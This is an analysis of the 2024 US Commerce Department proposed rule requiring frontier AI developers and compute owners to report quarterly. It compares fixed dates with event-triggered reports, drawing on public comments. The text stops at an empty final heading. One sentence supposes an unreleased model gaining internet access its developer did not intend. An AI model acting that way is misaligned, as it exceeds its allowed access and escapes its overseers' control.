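# Event-triggered versus quarterly reporting in the proposed US rule on frontier AI (2024)

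## What the proposed rule required, and when

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. BIS is best known for export controls, but it also surveys industries that matter to national defense, and it presented the AI rule as an extension of those surveys. The rule never took effect, and President Donald Trump rescinded the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Any AI reporting law still has to settle whether reports should be due at regular intervals or when particular events occur.

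### From an executive order to a quarterly rule

The rule began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring information from two groups. The first was companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, and they had to report its location and computing power.

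Biden asked for developers' information "on an ongoing basis" but did not set an interval. For computing clusters, the duty was to report "any such acquisition, development, or possession", which is closer to an event-triggered duty. BIS itself chose the quarterly schedule.

The rule's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president wide authority over industry for national defense. Section 705 of the Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president demand reports and records from any person. Congress made clear in 2003 that this includes information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government may not disclose confidential answers unless the president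 decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Congress has to keep renewing the Act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves its expiry to December 11, 2026, as part of a stopgap funding law that the president signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The power to demand information continues for two years after the Act expires.

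BIS holds this power by delegation and has normally used it one survey at a time. Under its existing regulations (15 CFR part 702), BIS sends a letter to each company it chooses to survey and sets the deadline in that letter. A company that does not reply can face a subpoena and then a court order.

BIS first used a mandatory survey, which it issued on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline in Biden's executive order. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution that companies would have to tell the government about models trained with large amounts of computing power, and about their safety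 testing. Three days after the survey went out, the White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that these companies "now must share this information". The survey covered a single point in time, but the order called for continuous reporting. BIS called the January survey a "pilot survey" when it announced the proposed rule on September 9 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

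The proposed rule was legally novel because it would have created a standing duty to report rather than a single survey. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the government had used section 705 mainly for one-off industry assessments, including a 1994 assessment of the AI industry. The new rule would have let BIS collect information indefinitely and change its questions as the technology changed. Critics such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected that the Act is an emergency statute and that there was no emergency. Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal argument, because nothing in the Act forbids a continuing survey.

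The rule would also have required a company to notice for itself when it had crossed a threshold, or was about to, and then tell BIS. In an ordinary survey, BIS identifies the company and contacts it first.

### Who would have had to report

BIS published the full proposal in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. It applied to any "covered U.S. person," meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It could cover universities and nonprofits as well as companies. The law firm Steptoe, in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), noted that BIS had left out foreign subsidiaries, which suggests that it did not mean to cover them.

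In practice the size thresholds did the narrowing. A covered person had to report only if it engaged in an "applicable activity", or planned to within six months. There were two such activities:

- conducting any AI training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and which has a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

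BIS defined a training run as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning a finished model. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The cluster's theoretical maximum speed is the figure "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

BIS took the training threshold from the interim figures in Biden's order but adjusted the cluster threshold. The order had set the networking speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data center. BIS raised the speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-site condition, which would have excluded some slower clusters but could have included a fast cluster spread over several buildings. The order also had a lower training threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly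 on biological sequence data, which BIS left for a separate survey.

A cluster at BIS's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that set the threshold for a reportable training run. Real training runs get only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. Even the smallest cluster covered by the rule could therefore start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly deadlines.

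BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the work would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

### The reporting cycle

Each cycle would have started with an emailed notification, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, identifying the applicable activities the company planned for the following six months. In BIS's example, a notification due on April 15 should include all activities planned until October 15 of the same year. Because the notifications were quarterly but each covered six months, they overlapped. A company that knew in April about a training run starting in September would have reported it in April and again in July.

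The email could be short, and the company gave the substantive information later, in its answers to a set of questions from BIS. It had 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found a notification or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time it was still incomplete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company had seven days and could ask for more time.

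BIS set itself no deadline for sending questions. If it took a week to send them after an April 15 notification, the answers would be due on May 22. If BIS then asked for clarification on June 1, the company would have to reply by June 8, five weeks before the next notification. The quarterly date therefore determined when BIS would learn that a training run or cluster existed, and details of security and testing would follow a month or two later.

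The questions had to address four topics:

- ongoing or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process;
- who owns and possesses the model weights (the numerical parameters that a model learns in training), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous capabilities, and what the company did in response;
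- other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

BIS attributed all four items to Biden's order, but the order's list ends with red-teaming. BIS added the broad last item and also reserved the right to ask about matters outside the list. As Steptoe stressed, the proposal gave BIS the power to collect data about security and testing, but not to require particular measures.

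For each of the seven quarters after filing a notification, a company had to report any new applicable activity or email an affirmation that it had none, even if its projects had ended. After seven affirmations in a row, it could stop until it next had something to report. A single large training run would thus have kept a developer responding every quarter for nearly two years.

### Events decide who reports, and the calendar decides when

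The proposed rule required a company to report to BIS only if it conducted a very large training run, acquired a very large cluster, or planned to do either. The company then had to report on four fixed dates a year, regardless of when its plans had last changed. An event-triggered rule could keep the same thresholds and questions but count each deadline from the event.

The later quarterly reports also depended partly on events. In the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation itself, BIS wrote that companies that had completed the January survey would not have to repeat what they had already reported, only "any additions, updates, or changes" since then. A company with nothing new could simply email a notice saying so. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* also describes the later reports as accounts of changes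 and new covered activities. On this reading, a quarterly report is a scheduled check for changes.

Developers may not be able to rely on the wording about additions, updates and changes, because it appears only in the preamble. The proposed regulation, section 702.7, instead provides for an affirmation of no applicable activities. A developer halfway through a long training run, with nothing new to say about it, could report "no changes" under the preamble but could hardly affirm that it had no applicable activities. BIS also did not say how large a change had to be before it counted.

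The preamble and the regulation also differ on the period a report covers. In the preamble, BIS described reports on activities that occurred during the quarter or were planned for the six months after it. Under the regulation, companies must identify activities planned for the six months after the notification, and its worked example covers only future activities. If the quarters are calendar quarters, the two versions compare as follows.

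| Notification due | Period covered, by the preamble | Plans covered, by the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | January to March, and plans to September 30 | Plans to October 15 |
| July 15 | April to June, and plans to December 31 | Plans to January 15 |
| October 15 | July to September, and plans to March 31 | Plans to April 15 |
| January 15 | October to December, and plans to June 30 | Plans to July 15 |

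The missing past quarter could matter more than the two-week difference at the far end, which is minor. A developer might file on April 15, decide on April 20 to start a large run, and finish it by the end of June. The preamble would require the run to be included in the July 15 notification, but the regulation is unclear, since the duty falls on a person who "engages in" an applicable activity or plans one, and by July 15 this developer is doing neither. Steptoe took the reports to cover the past quarter as well as future plans. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, an analysis by Egan, Simon and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, likewise called the required information "both backward- and forward-looking". BIS probably meant this, but a final rule would have needed to say so in the regulation, which is the binding part.

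### Why BIS chose quarters

BIS gave two reasons for the schedule. It wanted timely information on the safety and security of large models and clusters, and it thought regular dates would help companies plan and so ease their burden. The first reason fits the larger purpose BIS described in the Federal Register. It wanted an ongoing assessment of the AI industry, so that officials would have current information when deciding, for example, whether to stimulate the development of certain models or whether a model was secure enough for military use. The second reason holds only if companies find four known dates easier to manage than deadlines that arise from their own projects.

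BIS did not explain why three months was the right interval or compare it with any other. It listed the schedule first among the three subjects on which it particularly wanted comments, ahead of data storage and the thresholds. Until October 11, 2024, the public could comment on the frequency of the notifications and propose "alternatives for achieving timely reporting of the required information", which could include fewer dates, more dates, or no fixed dates.

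## The burden argument against quarterly reports

When BIS requested comments on the schedule, three trade associations asked for fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wanted one a year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wanted one or two a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions.

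None of them asked for event-triggered reporting. An annual report is still due on a fixed date, and the longer interval makes the schedule less responsive to events because a new training run may go unreported for longer. CCIA came closest, separately asking that a company affirm continued operation instead of filing a detailed report if it had already reported a model or cluster and nothing had changed. This would keep the fixed dates but require detailed reports only for new developments.

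The case for fewer reports is that each one takes a lot of specialists' time, that BIS underestimated how much, that quarterly reports add too little to justify the effort, and that BIS would struggle to process what it received. The groups also assumed that fewer reports would mean much less work.

### The 5,000-hour estimate

The Chamber gave the most detail on why a report would be burdensome. It said companies would have to coordinate the staff who run computing infrastructure, build models, test them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who support these teams. SIIA worried about start-ups in particular. That concern was weak in 2024, since BIS wrote in the Federal Register that its training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". However, BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow.

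All three groups divided BIS's total of 5,000 hours a year by 15 companies to get 333 hours per company, or about 83 a quarter. The Chamber called 333 hours a "maximum", but it is the lowest average, because 15 is the largest number of companies in BIS's range. With five companies, the same total comes to 1,000 hours each, or 250 a quarter.

BIS did not show how it reached 5,000 hours or how many companies the figure covered. CCIA wrote that BIS "vastly underestimates" the time involved, but it and the other two groups cited their members' experience in general terms and gave no hour counts. Any member that had completed BIS's January 2024 survey would have known roughly how long it took, and even an anonymous range would have made the complaint much easier to judge.

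The complaint is still plausible. Eighty-three hours is about two weeks' work for one person. Split equally among the five kinds of staff on the Chamber's list, that is about 17 hours each per quarter, which is not much time to describe a cluster's security or write up a round of red-team tests.

The average response to a BIS survey takes 11 hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about its whole survey program. BIS therefore expected an AI developer to spend at least 30 times as long over a year as a typical survey respondent. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* for the program shows that BIS bases its estimates on past surveys, which mostly collect standard company data through drop-down menus and check boxes. Those surveys are a poor guide to how long it takes to explain a red-team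 result. The same document describes open-ended questions as typically the most time-consuming kind. SIIA, despite its concern about burden, asked BIS to include more of them so that companies could explain their safety practices properly.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the quarterly schedule, argued in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance would cost very little compared with developing a large model or running a cluster. Rough figures support this. At $57.78 an hour, the federal pay rate BIS uses to cost its surveys, 333 hours a year comes to about $19,000. Engineers and lawyers at AI companies cost far more, but even ten times the hours at $300 an hour would come to about $1 million, while a cluster above BIS's threshold cost more than a billion dollars to build.

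Two other nonprofits also thought the burden was modest. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the youth advocacy movement Encode Justice, calls the rule "narrow, non-burdensome" and says a quarterly survey is generally adequate. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes the requirements as "thoughtfully limited in scope" in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), but takes no position on the schedule. A low total cost answers the claim that companies could not bear quarterly reports, but it does not show that four reports a year are worth more than two.

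### What a longer interval would save

Some of the reporting work, such as collecting sign-offs, getting legal review and assembling the document, recurs with every filing. The rest is gathering facts that the company must report sooner or later. If a company files *n* times a year, with a recurring cost *F* per filing and a fact-gathering cost *G* per year, its annual cost is *nF* + *G*. Filing less often reduces only *nF*.

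In 2026, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, proposed a similar change that would let public companies replace their three quarterly reports with one semi-annual report (they would still file an annual report). Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Regime for Public Companies* gives the SEC's cost estimates as about $330,000 a year for the three quarterly reports and $132,000 for the semi-annual one. The semi-annual report would cost 20% more than a single quarterly report, but filing one report instead of three would save the company 60%. In the formula, *F* is $99,000 and *G* is $33,000, so per-filing costs make up 90% of the cost of quarterly reporting.

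If that split held for AI reports, the trade groups would be largely right about the savings. The table applies that split and two other assumed splits to the 333-hour average.

| Share of cost that recurs with each filing | Four reports a year | Two reports | One report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the SEC's estimates) | 333 hours | 183 hours | 108 hours |
| 50% | 333 hours | 250 hours | 208 hours |
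| 10% | 333 hours | 317 hours | 308 hours |

The true share for AI reports is probably below 90%. A company must prepare full financial statements for every quarterly filing, whereas a developer reporting only changes writes up each red-team exercise once, whether the report is due in April or the following January. The law firm Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) also points out that the SEC's figures count only direct compliance costs and leave out effects such as a higher cost of capital. Wharton accounting scholars argue in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the SEC's proposal overstates the benefits of less frequent reporting and understates the harms.

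### Reporting the same cluster again

The proposed rule did not make clear whether a developer could report only changes, and all three trade groups complained about this. The Chamber asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. SIIA asked the same about models and clusters in continuous use, and CCIA found the wording unclear for a model or cluster that "remains in operation".

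They had good reason to ask, because the proposal is unclear about whether a company must keep reporting a large cluster it already owns. Under the proposed regulation, a company must report "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" such a cluster. These are events, so a company that merely still owns one arguably has nothing new to report. But in its request for comments, BIS wrote that everyone "with models or clusters exceeding the technical thresholds" should notify it each quarter, which suggests that ownership is enough. BIS's promise of a simple notice when nothing has changed appears only in the preamble. CCIA's affirmation of continued operation would have put something very similar into the binding text.

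This ambiguity affects the burden more than the choice of interval does. Suppose a company acquires one cluster and then does nothing else reportable for two years. If the duty covers only the acquisition, the company answers one set of detailed questions and sends seven short emails. If it covers continued ownership, the company notifies BIS eight times and answers questions each time. The Chamber's annual schedule would cut eight sets of answers to two. Clarifying that the duty covers only acquisition would cut them to one, and BIS would still hear from the company every quarter.

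The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from AI, wanted fuller reports but proposed a similar structure. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommended that a company's first report summarize all its applicable activities and safety and security measures to date, rather than just those of the latest quarter. Later reports would describe changes to those measures. The institute argued that a snapshot of one quarter has limited use, because BIS cannot judge a planned training run without knowing how well the company protects its models. Under this plan, a company would do more work at the start but would not have to describe the same safeguards again every three months. CCIA and the institute could probably have agreed on this structure, though not on how much the first report should contain.

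### Whether BIS could digest the reports

CCIA and SIIA both argued that quarterly reporting would strain BIS as well. CCIA said BIS would have to review a large amount of information quickly, and SIIA warned that the data could be less valuable if its volume was overwhelming.

The number of reports would have been small. Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would send 60 sets of answers, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plans for 28,000 responses a year in its survey program. But BIS bases its cost estimate for the program on only four full-time employees, and it typically takes 12 to 18 months to get from a request for a survey to the final report. At that pace, at least four more rounds of quarterly reports would arrive before BIS had finished with the first, and much of the benefit of fresh information would be lost.

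Reporting less often would not solve this by itself. If BIS kept the same questions, an annual report would contain most of the same facts in one long document. SIIA's other proposal, to limit the questions to points critical for national security, would reduce the volume directly. The Center for AI Policy shared the concern but concluded that BIS would need sufficient resources to make the reports useful. The Future of Life Institute asked for all the raw data from red-team tests, which would have increased the volume.

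### What BIS would lose with fewer reports

The trade groups had good reason to say that BIS had not justified a three-month interval, but they did not justify their own proposals either. CCIA wrote that one or two reports a year would be frequent enough to capture developments, without discussing how quickly developments occur.

The developer in the earlier example files on April 15 and decides on April 20 to start a large training run. The table shows when BIS would learn of the run under each schedule. The dates hold if BIS takes a week to send its questions, April 15 remains a filing date, and the final rule covers runs that have already finished.

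| Schedule | Notification | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| BIS: quarterly, 30 days to answer | July 15 | August 21 |
| CCIA: semi-annual, 60 days to answer | October 15 | December 21 |
| Chamber: annual, 30 days to answer | April 15 of the next year | May 22 of the next year |

BIS would wait four months for details under its own quarterly schedule, eight under CCIA's semi-annual option and thirteen under the Chamber's annual one. Each forecast would look six months ahead, so semi-annual reports would cover the whole year. Annual reports would leave out plans for the second half of each year unless BIS lengthened the forecast period, which the Chamber did not propose.

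The gap may explain a confusing sentence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI called the quarterly schedule "generally appropriate" but warned that "any reduction in the reporting frequency below six months would make it insufficient". The warning is confusing because it treats six months, an interval, as a frequency. MIRI most likely meant that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient, which rules out the Chamber's schedule but not a semi-annual one. However, the warning directly follows a mention of the six-month planning horizon, so MIRI may have meant that BIS should not shorten the horizon. Under either reading, MIRI was not endorsing longer intervals, since it expected that BIS might later need shorter ones.

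MIRI was also the only one of these commenters to suggest how to choose the interval. It wanted the interval to be proportional to the typical length of a large training run, but did not say what the proportion should be. It added that run length might stop being the main measure once AI systems can do AI research and models gain a lot from extra computing power while in use. MIRI also thought that rapid progress made it hard for developers to know all their activities six months ahead, and it wanted ad hoc reports of important developments between the quarterly dates.

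## Which events could trigger a report, and what each would miss

MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed ad hoc reports in addition to the quarterly ones, and three other nonprofits made similar proposals. BIS could also have dropped the fixed dates and required reports only when a triggering event occurred. Neither the four nonprofits nor the three trade associations, which wanted fewer fixed dates, asked for that. The idea is still worth testing because it seems to answer the trade groups' complaint about reporting the same model or cluster again when nothing has changed.

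The choice of event matters much more if event-triggered reports replace the quarterly ones, because BIS would then never learn about anything the chosen events left out. If event-triggered reports are added to the quarterly ones, the next quarterly report can cover what they missed.

### Event reports on top of the quarterly ones

MIRI gave the example of a company that files its quarterly report and then unexpectedly decides to train a model above the threshold. The company would have to tell BIS promptly, "for example within one business week". MIRI reasoned that large training runs often take months, but better algorithms and improvements made after training can raise a model's performance, and possibly its risks, much faster.

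The other proposals concern capabilities discovered in a model. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted companies to report within five days any major capability improvement with imminent implications for national defense. The Future of Life Institute proposed that companies report "unforeseen" dual-use capabilities within one week of discovering them, meaning capabilities that nobody would reasonably expect from a company's planned activities. The company would mention the capability again in its next quarterly report.

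The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was also worried about sudden breakthroughs between quarterly dates. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, however, would have BIS request the ad hoc reports, so BIS would have to hear about a breakthrough before it could ask about it. IAPS also recommended a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and outsiders, which could alert BIS to one.

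### The start of a training run

A rule without fixed dates might require a report within seven days of the start of any training run above 10^26 operations. A run passes that threshold long after it starts, so on the first day the developer knows only how much computing power it intends to use. If it plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and extends it because the results are good, the run becomes reportable weeks after it began. The rule would need another deadline, counted from the decision to go past 10^26.

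Fine-tuning makes the start date harder to determine. BIS counted it as training but did not say whether successive stages of training add up to one run. A model might need 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, its initial training on broad data, and another 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. If each stage is a separate run, neither is reportable. If they form a single run, it totals 1.2 × 10^26 operations and started on the first day of pre-training, perhaps months earlier. A developer that decided late to add the fine-tuning would have missed the seven-day deadline before it had reason to think the deadline applied.

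In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA complained that BIS had not clearly defined "training run" and asked for a list of activities that companies need not report. The ambiguity affects the quarterly schedule too, since the definition determines which runs count. But whether a run began on May 20 or June 10 doesn't matter if the report is due on July 15 either way.

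A start trigger works worse for continuous training. A developer that keeps training the same model on new data starts once and may never finish, so BIS would get only one report. BIS could require another report for every further 10^26 operations, but the smallest cluster covered by the rule, running at a third of its theoretical speed, would perform that many in about five weeks. A developer using it all year would have to file about ten reports.

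At the other extreme, some runs are too short for a start trigger to be much use. The Future of Life Institute calculated that a cluster performing 10^20 operations per second could train a biological model at the executive order's lower threshold within 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A report triggered by the start of such a run would almost certainly describe a finished model. BIS had left biological models for a separate survey.

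Developers can also make a model much more capable without another large run. MIRI listed fine-tuning for a particular skill, better prompting, access to external tools, and more computing power while the model is in use. It also wrote that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate held for two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold. Neither a start trigger nor the quarterly rule would cover that run unless BIS lowered the threshold.

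BIS would have some ways to check whether companies were reporting their training runs. The Future of Life Institute noted that data centers are well placed to notice spikes in use that may indicate large-scale training. MIRI wanted cluster owners to provide information about customers who stayed below the reporting threshold, since staying below it might be a sign of evasion.

### Two runs on a calendar

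The start trigger's main weakness is that BIS gets no advance notice. How much this matters depends on how early the developer makes its plans.

If a developer decided on May 1 to train a model above the threshold and started on June 1, BIS would first learn of the run on July 15, 75 days after the decision and 44 days after the start. The developer's previous notification, filed on April 15, would predate the decision. If BIS sent its questions on July 15, the answers would be due by August 14. On the smallest covered cluster, at a third of its theoretical speed, the run would have finished around July 6.

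A developer that decides on January 10 to start a run on July 1 must include the run in its January 15 notification, which covers the next six months, so BIS has 167 days' notice. The table compares BIS's schedule with the seven-day start trigger and with MIRI's proposal.

| Schedule | Decision on May 1, start on June 1 | Decision on January 10, start on July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's quarterly dates | July 15, 44 days after the start | January 15, 167 days before the start |
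| Start trigger, seven days | June 8, 7 days after the start | July 8, 7 days after the start |
| Quarterly dates plus MIRI's ad hoc notice | About May 8, 24 days before the start | January 15, 167 days before the start |

Requiring a report when training starts works better than the quarterly schedule for a hurried training run, but much worse for a planned one. MIRI's combination gives BIS advance notice of both because its deadline is counted from the decision to train rather than the start of training.

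Advance notice is valuable only if BIS can use it. MIRI wanted the reports partly because the government might need to prevent or halt dangerous AI development, but the proposed rule gave BIS no power to stop a training run. BIS could still have asked about security early enough for the developer to improve its protections. If it sent questions on January 15, it would have answers by February 14, more than four months before training began.

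BIS could also have required notice a fixed time before training starts, such as 30 days. The reporting rule would then impose a waiting period on any developer that decided quickly to train a model, which is a much larger burden than filling in a questionnaire.

All these dates assume that it is clear when a developer has "decided". Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to say when a project counts as "planned". It gave the examples of an early-stage idea inside a start-up and a plan without the resources to carry it out. If the developer in the January case regarded its run as only an idea until it reserved the computing power in March, it would first report the run on April 15, and BIS's notice would shrink from 167 days to 77. MIRI's ad hoc notice has the same problem, because its one-week deadline also depends on a decision date.

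MIRI also thought that fixed dates might tempt developers to begin a risky run just after filing, and that ad hoc reports could reduce the temptation. A company that files on April 15 and decides on a run the next day has 90 days before it must tell BIS. The forecast requirement limits this incentive, because a company that already has a plan on April 15 must report it. But since it is unclear what counts as a plan, a company could put off the formal decision until April 16, and BIS would have trouble proving that it had decided earlier. An ad hoc deadline would cut the delay gained by waiting from three months to about a week. There is no evidence that any developer would have timed its runs this way, though closing the gap would add little burden.

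The Future of Life Institute suggested another way to deal with runs that fit between two filing dates. It noted that 10^19 operations per second might be a better cluster threshold than 10^20, because that is roughly the speed needed to finish a 10^26 run in one quarter. At 10^19, the run would take about 116 days even at full theoretical speed, and quarterly dates are at most 92 days apart. With the lower threshold, BIS would at least know about every cluster on which a developer could start and finish a reportable run between filings. The institute also wanted data centers to notify BIS promptly of significant hardware acquisitions, alongside routine updates. A hardware purchase is probably easier to date than the start of a run, although a large cluster may grow in stages.

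### The release of a model

A release trigger would require a report when a developer makes a model available outside the company. Compliance would be easy to check because BIS could learn of releases from the news. Developers have also usually finished at least some of their red-team testing by then, so they could answer BIS's questions about the results.

But under a release trigger, BIS would learn nothing about models that a company uses only internally, or about a model's security during training. This is a serious gap, because the rule's questions cover the protection of training and model weights. A thief can steal the weights of a model that is never released. An unreleased model could also cause trouble by itself, for example by gaining internet access its developer didn't mean to give it. BIS might not even know that such a model existed. MIRI warned in 2024 that important developments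 might increasingly happen inside AI companies instead of in public, and it wanted BIS to ask companies how they were using AI to speed up their own research.

The date of a release can also be unclear. A developer may give a model to outside testers, then to a few customers, and only later to the public, and the rule would have to specify which step counts. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) points out that companies often need to combine safeguards in the model with safeguards in the application built on it. A company could therefore change the risks considerably by putting an old model into a new product, without releasing a new model.

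For models with publicly available weights, a report after release comes too late to influence the decision to release, since the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. It may also be unclear who should report. Mozilla described a volunteer who contributes to a large open-source project without knowing who started it, where they are or what they plan to do next. That volunteer could hardly be responsible for telling BIS about a release, and the project may have no controlling organization to do so.

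### A material change

A material-change trigger would require a company to report significant changes to the facts it had given BIS. These changes might involve a model's capabilities, its security or the company's plans, so the trigger could cover internal models and improvements that need little computing power. CCIA's affirmation of continued operation was similar, since a company could use the affirmation only if there had been no "subsequent developments", but CCIA did not say which developments would count.

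The company would first have to judge whether an event required a report, which would be difficult under the proposals based on capabilities. Under Palisade's wording, a company has to decide whether an improvement is major, whether it affects national defense, and whether the effect is imminent. Defense officials are better placed than an AI developer to answer the last two questions. On the first, SIIA warned that the benchmarks developers used in 2024 measured general performance imperfectly and could be gamed, and that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage.

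The Future of Life Institute gave an example that shows how two honest companies could reach different conclusions from the same test. Suppose 100 biology experts find that a model gives, on average, 10% more help with developing a biological weapon than other methods do, but ten of them get 20% more. A company that looks at the average may see nothing unexpected, while one that looks at the highest results may think it has a week to notify BIS. The institute used the example to argue that BIS should receive the raw data. It added that testers sometimes discard anomalous results as one-offs, though these may be the earliest sign of an unforeseen capability.

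The institute's definition lets BIS compare a new capability with what it could reasonably expect from the company's reported plans. But those plans come from the quarterly notifications, so this trigger would not work well if BIS abolished them. Palisade's separate proposal for capability forecasts could make the comparison more precise. Companies would estimate when they or others would develop models with certain security-relevant capabilities, such as powerful offensive hacking. A capability that arrived a year before the company's own estimate would be hard to call expected.

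Counting the deadline from discovery also gives companies a reason to test their models less, because they would then discover fewer capabilities and have less to report. Regular questions about testing would help BIS notice if a company tested less, which is another reason to keep some scheduled reports.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* proposed that BIS use performance instead of computing power to decide which models the rule covered. Although this proposal is about who reports rather than when, it would affect the choice of trigger because a developer cannot measure a model's performance before training it. A trigger at the start of training would have to depend on a forecast of performance, and the first firm evidence that the rule applied would be a test result.

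If BIS relied on material-change reports alone, it would have trouble telling why a company had sent nothing. The company might have had no changes, or it might have overlooked one, decided that it was immaterial, or hidden it. Under the quarterly rule in the Federal Register, a company that had reported once would owe BIS at least an affirmation on each of the next seven quarterly dates, so BIS would easily notice a missing one. BIS could also act more easily on a false affirmation than on an omission, which the company could defend as an honest judgment about what was material. Neither system would help BIS find a company that had never reported anything.

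Three of the nonprofits also wanted BIS to hear from people inside the companies. Palisade proposed that employees be able to email concerns to BIS's notification address, with protection from retaliation if possible and anonymity if not. Companies would have to confirm that their nondisclosure agreements did not prevent this. Palisade also wanted BIS to interview employees from several teams every quarter. The Future of Life Institute argued that researchers are likely to encounter a worrying capability first and could tell BIS faster than the company's normal procedures would allow. Together with IAPS's voluntary channel, these proposals would give BIS a way to learn of a material change even if management thought it unimportant.

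### Whether event reports would be fewer

Event-triggered reporting would mean fewer filings than the quarterly schedule only for a company with fewer than four reportable events a year. A developer with one large run, one release and one material change in a year would send three reports. With two runs, two releases and one material change, it would send five.

In 2024, event reports would almost certainly have been fewer than quarterly reports, because few if any models exceeded the training threshold. That would change as more companies trained such models, and each company could also train more than one a year.

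Across the industry, 15 companies filing quarterly would send 60 notifications a year. A trigger at the start of each training run would produce more than that if developers began more than 60 qualifying runs a year. About six clusters of the smallest covered size could reach 60 if each trained one model after another at the 10^26 threshold, again at a third of theoretical speed. Developers often want much larger runs, so the number of reports would rise more slowly than the industry's computing power.

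BIS could also change how many training runs the rule covers by moving the threshold. Mozilla wanted it to review the thresholds every six months so that the rule would not gradually cover many models besides frontier ones. MIRI expected that more efficient training might require lower thresholds, which would bring in more runs.

Quarterly reports also have the advantage of combining events. A company with five reportable events between April 15 and July 15 would send one notification and answer one set of questions. Under an event-only rule with the same procedure, it would send five notifications and could have several sets of questions open at once, each with its own 30-day deadline. The fixed cost of each filing, which was the trade groups' best argument for annual reports, would therefore also count against event reports.

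MIRI's version would add ad hoc reports to the quarterly ones, but probably only a few. A company would send an extra notice only about a run that it had not included in its previous quarterly report, and the notice could be as short as the quarterly email.

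## What became of the rule, and how later laws time their reports

BIS never chose between quarterly and event-triggered reports. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Since then, BIS appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws, and the EU has filled in the details of its AI Act, which became law a month before BIS published its proposal. All three use event triggers, and California and the EU also use fixed intervals.

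### The rule's legal status

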